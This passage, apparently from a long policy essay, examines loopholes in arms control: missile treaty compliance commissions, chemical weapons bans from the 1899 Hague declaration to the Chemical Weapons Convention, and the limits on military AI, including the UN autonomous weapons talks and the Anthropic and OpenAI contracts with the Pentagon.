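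The United States left the treaty in August 2019. It did not publish the data behind its accusation, so outsiders could not check the accusation, although its NATO allies accepted it. Whether a missile complies with a range limit depends on how it performs in flight, and the inspections that might have helped had ended in 2001, after both sides destroyed their declared missiles.

### How the commissions handled ambiguities

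American and Soviet negotiators expected disagreements over wording from the start. At the first session of SALT in 1969, they discussed a permanent body to deal with them, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976). The 1972 agreements created the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise questions about compliance and about situations that "may be considered ambiguous". A 1976 White House paper in the Ford Library describes how American officials compared their intelligence with the wording of the agreements before deciding what to do.

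A government could call suspicious activity "ambiguous" and ask about it without accusing the other side of cheating. The commission met in private. It could clarify facts and agree on procedures, but it could not impose a ruling because neither side could outvote the other.

In 1973, American satellites spotted new Soviet silos that looked like a violation of the Interim Agreement, which banned new ICBM silos. Soviet officials explained that they were underground control centers for launching missiles from other silos, and later intelligence led the US government to accept this. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* still included them in a 1978 review of alleged violations, and the list in the CIA's archive includes the complaint that their design was too similar to that of a missile silo. Even if the explanation was true, a control center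 that looked like a missile silo made the launcher count harder to trust.

The Soviet Union had complaints too. The United States had put large shelters over some Minuteman silos during construction work, and Soviet officials said the shelters blocked their satellites' view. The United States first made the shelters smaller and later stopped using them. In 1976 Soviet officials admitted that they were late in dismantling old launchers, and they finished the work within months.

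The Senate Intelligence Committee expected the Soviets to test every ambiguity, but still called the commission a valuable forum. The commission worked best when both governments wanted to keep the agreement and one of them could explain or change what was in dispute. The commission could do little about the SS-19, because the two sides had disagreed over the meaning of "heavy" before signing.

New START had its own commission, which met regularly until October 2021. Russia argued there that it could not confirm that dozens of American submarine tubes and bombers had permanently lost their nuclear role. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the numerical limits.

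### After New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026, and no treaty has replaced it. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months. By October there was not even a tacit arrangement, according to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the limits on warheads, missiles and launchers for a time, but the United States did not want to limit its forces while China was expanding its own. Some older agreements on preventing accidents and misunderstandings remain in force.

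China's growing arsenal makes it harder to repeat the old approach of binding ceilings. Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* cites Pentagon estimates that China had about 200 warheads in 2020, has about 600 now, and could have 1,000 by 2030. If the United States, Russia and China could each have 1,550 deployed warheads, the United States would face as many as 3,100 from the other two. China and Russia would not accept a combined total below that of the United States and its nuclear-armed allies. Brookings therefore proposes that governments exchange information about their forces and plans instead of agreeing to binding ceilings. These exchanges might reduce fear of the unknown, but they would not stop any country from building more warheads.

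On November 19, 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained neither limits nor steps toward them, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. But Trump said China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, and called that "a hard thing".

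The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* presents advance notice of missile launches as a more realistic first step. It also discusses a voluntary promise by all three countries to keep New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Lewis thinks China would stay below that number even if it loaded all its launchers, so the promise would barely constrain it. Without inspections, however, the promise would have the same weakness as the 1972 freeze, because satellites could help to check the number of launchers but not show how many warheads each missile carried.

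## Bans on chemical weapons: from gas shells to any toxic chemical

The missile treaties limited launchers because satellites could not detect warheads. The first treaty on poison gas also regulated a means of delivery. On July 29, 1899, governments at the first Hague peace conference agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The delegates had to imagine the weapon they were banning, because no army had such a shell in service.

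The text in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (the ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross) applies only to wars between states that have joined it. It also releases them all once an outside state enters the war. Almost every part of the declaration left something out:

| Wording | What it left open |
|---|---|
| "use" | Making and storing gas shells |
| "projectiles" | Gas released from cylinders on the ground |
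| "sole object" | Shells that also scatter metal fragments |
| "asphyxiating or deleterious" | Possibly tear gas and other irritants that rarely kill |
| Binding only between members | Any war that an outside state joins |

The drafters had some reason to write "sole object", because ordinary high-explosive shells also give off poisonous fumes. In May 1915, The Spectator contrasted deliberate gas attacks with the fumes from lyddite, a British explosive. But "main object" would have exempted ordinary shells just as well. When Britain joined the declaration in August 1907, its envoy in The Hague quoted it without the word "sole", according to a British foreign ministry treaty paper (FCDO, 1907), although the authentic French text contains the word.

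### Chlorine at Ypres

Germany first tried to deliver chemicals in shells, firing an irritant at French positions in October 1914 and another at the Russians in January 1915. Both attempts failed, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*. Fritz Haber, the chemist who led Germany's gas program, then proposed chlorine, which is heavier than air and sinks into trenches. Friedrich and James (2017), in *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I*, report that Haber would have preferred shells for chlorine too. The army wanted to save ammunition, so he suggested releasing the gas from cylinders and letting the wind carry it.

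On April 22, 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium released about 150 tons of chlorine from 1,600 large cylinders and 4,130 small ones along six kilometers of front. The wind had spoiled seven earlier attempts. At 50 to 100 meters from the cylinders, the gas made up about 0.5% of the air. It reportedly killed about 1,000 soldiers and injured 5,000. The Germans captured 60 guns but had too few reserves nearby to advance much further.

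Using cylinders kept Germany within the letter of the ban on "projectiles", but the shortage of shells seems to explain the choice better than the law does. Vec (2017), in *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology*, reports that historians have found only later legal justifications and no document showing the precise motive. Haber said in 1923 that Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, had apparently reviewed the legal question himself and had no doubts.

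In June 1915, the Cologne Gazette defended the method in a semi-official article, summarized in the Evening Post's *Defence of Use of Gas* (1915). It argued that the Hague rule was meant to stop gas shells from raining down on men who could not see them coming or escape. Letting the air carry gas toward a trench, it said, was more like flooding the trench, which armies had always been allowed to do. But the men at Ypres also had little chance to escape, since a Belgian government report quoted in Literary Digest's *Moral Aspects of Asphyxiation* (1915) described soldiers vomiting and spitting blood within a minute and a half of the gas reaching them.

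This defense also implied that Germany's next step was illegal. Haber returned to gas shells after Ypres because the wind was too unreliable. German lawyers later defended the shells by relying on the word "sole". Some argued that a gas shell's main purpose was to make the enemy harmless, so spreading gas was not its sole purpose. On that reading, no shell could break the rule, since armies fire every shell to make the enemy harmless.

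Germany also claimed that France had used gas first. The official *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas* (1915) published French instructions from that February for grenades and cartridges filled with an irritant. According to the instructions, the vapors were not deadly, "at least when small quantities are used". The German government treated this as an admission that larger amounts would kill, but each grenade weighed only 400 grams. The claim also weakened Germany's other arguments, because justifying an act as retaliation for an illegal one means accepting that the first act was illegal.

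### The general rule against poison

Germany's critics could also cite Article 23(a) of the Hague rules on land warfare, which banned "poison or poisoned weapons" without specifying how an army delivered the poison. The introduction to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* treats the declaration as applying this older rule to one weapon. If so, the declaration's narrow wording about projectiles did not permit Germany to use gas cylinders.

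German lawyers replied that gas was not "poison" in the sense of the article. They had some support from before the war, when most legal commentators explained the article with examples such as poisoned wells and food. Even a French law professor, Antoine Pillet, wrote in 1918 that the article covered only liquids and solids, because governments had dealt with gas separately. But another Frenchman, Frantz Despagnet, had compared poisoning the air to poisoning water in 1905. The case against Germany was probably stronger, since the article had no exception for gas and the declaration did not create one. Still, the declaration's more specific rule gave Germany's lawyers an argument they would not have had under the article's general rule alone.

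The Allies soon used gas too, and called it retaliation. Under its own terms, the declaration stopped binding anyone no later than April 1917, when the United States, which had never joined it, entered the war. *Chemical Weapons Use Doctrine in the 20th Century* puts the war's total at 110,000 tons of chemical weapons and 100,000 deaths.

### Any method, but only use

The Geneva Protocol of June 17, 1925, banned armies from using poisonous gases in war, along with "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". Its wording closely followed a clause in the Treaty of Versailles that had banned Germany from making or importing such gases. The Protocol dropped the words "projectiles" and "sole object", so it no longer mattered whether the gas came from a shell, a cylinder or an aircraft.

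The protocol did not ban making or owning chemical weapons. Its negotiators were attending a conference on the arms trade and first treated gas as a trade issue, but industry needed many of the same chemicals, according to The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological weapons. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* adds that the negotiators had no legal basis for regulating production while no treaty in force outlawed the weapons themselves.

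Governments therefore went on preparing for gas warfare. Britain made more than 40,000 tons of mustard gas during the Second World War. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study whether to "drench Germany with poison gas" (Schmidt, 2017, *Preparing for Poison Warfare*). Churchill thought it absurd to worry about morality. The chiefs advised against using gas because Germany would retaliate against London and gas might slow the Allied advance in France.

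Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of reprisal restrains armies in wartime more than international disapproval does, and the British documents fit that view. Many countries that joined the protocol also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so for them it was mainly a ban on using gas first. It gave little protection to people who could not retaliate. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, although both countries had joined the protocol.

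### From a list of weapons to a test of purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in effect since 1997, bans making, owning and using chemical weapons. It has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out its inspections.

The drafters could not simply ban every poisonous chemical. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and factories use phosgene, another gas from the First World War, to make plastics. The convention instead uses a general purpose criterion, a ban defined by the purpose for which someone holds a thing. The definition, which NTI reproduces, works in three steps:

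1. Ask whether the chemical can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its effect on the body, or whether it is an ingredient for making such a chemical.
2. If so, ask what the holder intends to do with it. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.
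3. Check that the "types and quantities" fit the stated purpose.

A chemical that fails the second or third step is a chemical weapon, even if it is still in a drum. The convention separately bans munitions and equipment specifically designed to spread such chemicals.

Under the 1899 Hague declaration, a gas shell could be legal if it also had a purpose other than spreading gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder has a permitted purpose for it, and a permitted purpose for part of a stock does not make the rest legal.

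Inspectors cannot visit everyone who owns a poisonous chemical, so the convention has a second layer. Three lists, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely check. The main thresholds are amounts per year at one site:

| Chemicals | Example | Declare above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few uses except as weapons | Sarin, mustard gas | 100 grams for medical or research laboratories | Any declared site |
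| Schedule 2: some industrial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | 1 kilogram to 1 ton, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms to 10 tons |
| Schedule 3: large industrial use | Phosgene | 30 tons | 200 tons |
| Most other organic chemicals | Many solvents | 200 tons, or 30 tons for some groups | 200 tons |
| Chlorine | | No duty | None |

A country may also hold no more than one ton of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for permitted purposes. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a guide for student delegates, explains that the ban covers any chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule.

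### Novichok

Soviet chemists began developing the nerve agents known as Novichok in the 1970s. A Russian scientist disclosed the program in 1992, but when the convention took effect, its schedules did not include the main Novichok agents. The general purpose criterion still made them illegal as weapons from that day, even though a list-based ban would not have covered them.

In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died in July after handling a discarded bottle of the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The agent was not listed in the schedules, but neither government could usefully argue that this made the attack lawful.

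In November 2019 the members added several groups of Novichok agents to Schedule 1, their first change to the schedules. The amendment took effect in June 2020 and made small-scale production of these agents subject to declaration, inspection and the one-ton cap. Listing the agents also meant publishing information about their structure, which carried some risk of helping others make them.

The new entries were soon out of date. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent from the same family. The OPCW found that the agent was structurally similar to those on the new list but was not itself listed. Modifying a molecule can take less time than amending a treaty. Britain considers it highly likely that Russia killed Navalny in 2024 with epibatidine, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session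 of the Conference of the States Parties*. Epibatidine, a poison first found in a South American frog, is not on any of the schedules either.

Earlier listing would probably not have prevented the Salisbury attack. Declarations depend on governments to report what they have, and a government planning a secret poisoning would be unlikely to declare the poison.

### Tear gas and sleeping gas

The convention allows police to use tear gas but bans it "as a method of warfare", so the same canister can be legal or illegal depending on how it is used. The rule makes practical sense because soldiers under attack may be unable to tell an irritant from a lethal gas and may retaliate with something worse. Both sides had used irritants before Ypres.

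But the convention does not define "method of warfare" or "law enforcement", so the boundary between them is not exact. Using riot-control agents in trench warfare is clearly a method of warfare. In November 2026 Ukraine published a report accusing Russia of using these agents on the battlefield. Britain told the OPCW's members that the report's method was credible and its finding showed a violation, and called for the organization to identify those responsible.

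Drugs that act on the brain are harder to regulate. In October 2002 Chechen gunmen took more than 800 hostages in a Moscow theater. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol related to the painkiller fentanyl before they stormed the building, and about 130 hostages died, nearly all from the drug. Russia could call the operation law enforcement, a purpose the treaty permits. Yet the dose that knocks out one person may kill another, and a government that stocks such aerosols for its police could also give them to its army.

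In December 2021 the members decided, by 85 votes to 10, that using these drugs as aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement. The decision, which Russia opposed, narrows the exception without amending the convention. It does not cover drugs delivered in other ways, such as by dart.

### Inspections that nobody requests

Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it cannot refuse the inspection. Gade (2013), a former OPCW chief inspector, calls challenge inspections the convention's most significant feature.

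No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser would have to name a site, which might expose its intelligence sources, and inspectors who found nothing would appear to clear the accused. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria. This would have been a better legal course, but an inspection might not have found much, because the accuser would have had to choose the right site. Syria had declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons, and by January 2026 the OPCW had information suggesting that more than 100 others might have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*.

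### Is a purpose harder to prove?

*Fundamental Provisions*, by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), describes the test of types and quantities as an objective check on what a government says about its intentions. This answers a possible objection that inspectors can find a banned object but cannot see an intention.

This check works much better for some chemicals than for others. Ten tons of sarin would be illegal whatever the owner said, because no permitted purpose needs that much. Chlorine is different. Suppose a city of one million people uses 200 liters of water per person per day and treats each cubic meter with 2 grams of chlorine:

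1,000,000 × 0.2 cubic meters × 2 grams × 365 days ≈ 146 tons a year

The city needs about as much chlorine in a year as Germany released at Ypres. An inspector who found 150 tons there could not tell from the quantity alone whether it was meant for weapons. So the objection is strong for common chemicals that nobody has yet used as weapons.

It is much weaker after an attack, because the use shows the purpose. In 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that this was the first time the organization's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. In one of the attacks, a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a hospital. The investigators had to establish who dropped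 it, but not whether a cylinder was a projectile or whether the chlorine was for treating water.

A list of banned objects would not have solved the problem of hidden stocks either. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor let inspectors into sites they had been unable to enter for more than ten years. In May 2026 they found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported. In August Syria destroyed 42 munitions, which FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed as progress in dealing with Assad's program. The inspectors' difficulty had been getting access to the sites, not working out what an aerial bomb was for.

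## Limits on military AI: human approval and where a model runs

The Chemical Weapons Convention classifies a chemical as a weapon based on what its holder intends to do with it. Two other treaties define banned weapons by how they work, which an engineer can check by taking one apart.

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 outlaws mines designed to explode through the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". Charges that a soldier sets off with a switch remain legal. The American Claymore, which fires about 700 steel balls, is therefore legal with a hand-held switch but banned with a tripwire. A weaker rule from 1996 had covered only mines "primarily designed" to be triggered by the victim. The drafters of the 1997 treaty dropped "primarily". The same word had helped the Soviet ship Kiev pass through the Turkish Straits.

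This limit on form closely matches the harm. Mines maim farmers and children decades after a war because a footstep can still set them off, while a charge that a person must detonate is much less dangerous once the soldiers leave. Such charges are also more work for an army, which has to keep somebody watching. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, so they evidently did not think command-detonated mines could fully replace the banned ones.

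The United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but its army built a system called Spider that complies with it. When someone touches one of Spider's tripwires, an operator gets a signal and decides whether to fire the grenades. Early plans included an override that would have let the tripwire fire them directly, so a software setting would have determined whether Spider was a weapon the treaty allows or one it bans. The army later dropped the override.

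The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, because many fail to explode and then act like mines. It exempts a weapon that meets all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
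- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it if self-destruction fails.

The German SMArt 155 artillery shell qualifies for the exemption. It releases two submunitions that drift down on parachutes, scan the ground with radar and infrared sensors, and fire a metal slug into the roof of an armored vehicle. The shell was in service years before the treaty, and Germany had argued for exempting weapons of this type, so the negotiators wrote the conditions to fit it. The United States, again outside the treaty, replaced a rocket that scattered 404 bomblets with one that sprays about 180,000 tungsten fragments over a similar target and leaves no bomblets behind.

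Under the third condition, a submunition must find a single target, so it has to select that target itself after the gunner has fired, with nobody approving the choice. A treaty written to protect civilians therefore made a small amount of machine autonomy a legal requirement for these weapons.

### Approving each attack or limiting it

Governments discussing autonomous weapons can choose between two main kinds of rule. A human-approval rule requires a person to authorize each attack. The other kind lets the machine pick the target but restricts what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times, and requires its behavior to be predictable. The chair of the UN talks raised this choice by asking delegates whether people can exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

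Human approval has the attraction of a simple line, and it identifies someone to hold responsible. Its weakness is that the rule covers the act of approving and not the thought behind it. Suppose software flags 1,000 targets, 10% of them wrongly, and the officers who review them catch one error in five:

wrong attacks = targets flagged × error rate × share of errors missed = 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 80

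A person has approved all 80, so nobody has broken the rule. This is relabelling, since the machine's decision now carries a human's name.

The best-known evidence on how long officers spend on each decision comes from Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine of an Israeli system called Lavender. Anonymous intelligence officers told him that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person the system flagged as a militant, mostly to confirm that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that speed one officer could approve 180 targets an hour. The Israeli military disputed the account, saying that the system only cross-referenced intelligence and that analysts had to check each target independently.

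Air defense crews have little time to decide because the threats are fast. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an incoming missile. The British inquiry found that the Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system.

Experiments suggest that people defer to machines even without such pressure. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, put students in a flight simulator. Those with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while those with only the instruments missed 3% of them. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with a little knowledge of AI relied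 on it too much, those with none were slightly averse to it, and the bias leveled off among the most knowledgeable. Neither experiment tested soldiers in combat, but both suggest that the value of an approval depends on who gives it and what other information they have.

Limits on the attack itself don't depend on anyone's attention. If a drone can attack at most four times per launch, it can make at most four mistaken attacks, however tired its operator is. But a cap on each drone doesn't limit the number of drones, and 250 drones with four attacks each bring the total back to 1,000. "Predictable" is also hard to define for a system that learns from data.

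Both kinds of rule are difficult to verify. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements, such as the neutron readings that distinguished two Soviet missiles under the INF Treaty, and that AI has no equivalent. Satellite images cannot show whether a drone's software waits for human approval. Even after an attack, public information often does not establish how much a human was involved, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Limits on area and duration are somewhat easier to check because strikes have a time and a place, but an outsider would still need to know what limits the commander had set.

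### The UN talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols include the ban on blinding lasers. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on elements of a possible agreement. They adopted the result by consensus on September 4, 2026, as their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

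The definition moved toward capability. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, a December 2025 draft, described a combination of weapons and "technological components" that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Hours before the final adoption, the chair stated for the record that "is capable of" governed the whole definition. According to the United Nations transcript, the group had considered and rejected proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. A government could not exclude a weapon from the definition by calling it something else, as the Soviet navy did with its "antisubmarine cruiser".

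The chair also described an exception for systems that engage a "specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation. A system still counts if they choose only a category of target and it finds the members. The definition would then probably cover the SMArt 155 when gunners fire it at whatever armor may be in an area, but not when they fire it at a tank company they have located. The next dispute could be over how large or scattered a "specific group" may be.

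The draft text uses both kinds of rule for human control. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a paragraph calling for a responsible chain of command and for limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements. Under the December version, a system also should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, and people should be able to deactivate it in time. None of these provisions required a person to approve each attack.

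The draft lost some of its stricter limits as it was revised. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that the July version no longer restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning and an ordinary bus by the afternoon, and a machine may not detect the change. The ICRC also proposed banning autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, which applies the definition of a landmine to these weapons. Austria said after the September session that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

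The main positions in the autumn of 2026, as the delegations stated them or as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported them from Reuters, were these:

| States | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Start negotiating a binding agreement now |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should decide how to exercise human control |
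| United States, Israel | Opposed the proposed move to binding rules |
| Turkey | Accepts the text as a reference, but not as a step toward a binding agreement or as a demand for constant human control |
| United Kingdom | Wants a new mandate within the convention that builds on the agreed text |
| China | Wants a mandate that all parties can accept |

The review conference met in Geneva from November 16 and ended early on Saturday, November 21. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the parties gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The proposal from the seven countries failed. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.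 Yet in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside this convention, as governments did with the landmine and cluster munition treaties after talks within it had produced too little for them. Those treaties imposed strong bans, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both. An autonomous weapons treaty without those three would leave out much of the military power it was meant to restrain.

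### What the American directive requires

The United States has its own rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The version dated January 25, 2023 requires systems designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2026 contract with OpenAI refers to this version.

The directive does not require human approval, though people often read it that way. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and sets out how the department may develop and field such weapons. The weapons must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask the operator for more input. Senior officials must review most new designs before development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt from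 review, including supervised defenses of bases and ships against attacks too fast for people to handle. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

The policy's limits therefore depend mostly on how "appropriate" is interpreted. A commander who activates a weapon over a defined area for an hour may have exercised enough judgment for every attack it then makes. This is reasonable for missile defense, where approving each shot may be impossible. But a private contract that forbids only what the policy forbids would still allow weapons a good deal of autonomy.

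### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the question of what the policy allows became a commercial dispute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare in its terms of use for military customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In the fall of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

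Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for each. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and said that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but he objected to them because current models were not reliable enough to power them.

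So the weapons restriction limited form, but the reason for it was based on the models' capability, and better models could remove that reason. Like any approval rule, it could also be satisfied by cursory approval. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", so a weapon would fall outside the definition even if a person approved a target every 20 seconds.

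The department objected to a supplier setting the limits, but did not argue that it wanted to build such weapons with Claude. On February 24 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a status meant for companies that might sabotage military systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

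A department memo also accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote it, later explained that Anthropic's leaders had offered in December to consider waiving their restrictions if the department called them in real time. The offer would have loosened the ban, but officers would have had to call a company in the middle of an operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control beyond its terms of use. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

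Anthropic could not have enforced the restrictions, which the court found were purely contractual. After handing over the finished model, Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool in the government version recorded risk scores, but Anthropic had no access to them.

The courts have split. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, considering a designation under a different law, ruled 2–1 for the department. The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that the department could reasonably fear it would add more, whatever the company's motives (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked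 the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own deal as Anthropic's collapsed, and published parts of it in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The two companies' terms compare like this:

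| | Anthropic's terms, which the department rejected | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
| Where the model runs | On partners' platforms and department systems | In the cloud only |
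| Company's view of its use | None | Through its own safety software and cleared staff |

OpenAI's stated red line is no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", but its contract permits all lawful purposes and prohibits directing such weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause may rule out very little, because Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but lets the department field autonomous weapons after review. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so a looser directive later would not loosen the contract, but the current policy is already permissive.

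The surveillance terms had a similar gap, which the parties repaired within days. The first version barred "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information under existing law, which would have allowed the use of purchased data that worried Amodei. Language added by March 2 explicitly covers commercially acquired personal information, and the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Because the terms use the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", the ban still doesn't cover data collected by accident.

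### Does it matter where the model runs?

To limit use in weapons, OpenAI relies more on where its models run than on the contract's wording. The models run in data centers, not on "edge" devices, which are computers in the field such as the one inside a drone. OpenAI argues that models deployed this way could not power fully autonomous weapons, "as this would require edge deployment".

The argument is partly right. Radio links fail, and enemies jam them, so a drone that has to finish its attack alone needs its software on board. Commands can also arrive too late to steer a drone into a moving truck. With a two-second delay, a drone flying at 30 meters per second travels 60 meters before it receives the command.

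A two-second satellite delay doesn't matter when choosing which truck to attack. American crews in Nevada have for years flown armed drones on the other side of the world with about that delay. If a person can direct a weapon over a link, software in a data center can send the same commands. The software could also pick the targets and leave the last few seconds to a simple onboard guidance system, like the one the SMArt 155 artillery shell had 25 years ago. Or it could help engineers write the drone's own targeting software, so that the drone would need no link during the attack.

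The December draft of the UN definition would cover the first two arrangements, because "technological components" that work together as one system can be thousands of kilometers apart. A rule that a model may run only in the cloud is a form-based limit on one part of the system. The department could follow that rule and still move the restricted job, choosing targets, to the cloud.

Claude's military uses show how much a model can contribute without being inside a weapon. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among them. The Washington Post, quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, reported in March that the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran. According to Fox News, the US military said that humans made the final decisions in that campaign. Neither report shows that Claude chose a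 target. But if a model did draft a target list and officers approved it line by line, this would satisfy both a cloud-only rule and a human-approval rule. How much the officers decided for themselves would depend on how long they spent reviewing the list.

Where a model runs does affect oversight. OpenAI can run and update classifiers, programs that screen requests for forbidden uses, and it says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic had no such visibility into how its model was used. OpenAI therefore has more ability than Anthropic had to interfere with a model during an operation, even though the department said it feared Anthropic having that power. The department's lawyers ended up citing trust to explain the different treatment of the two companies.

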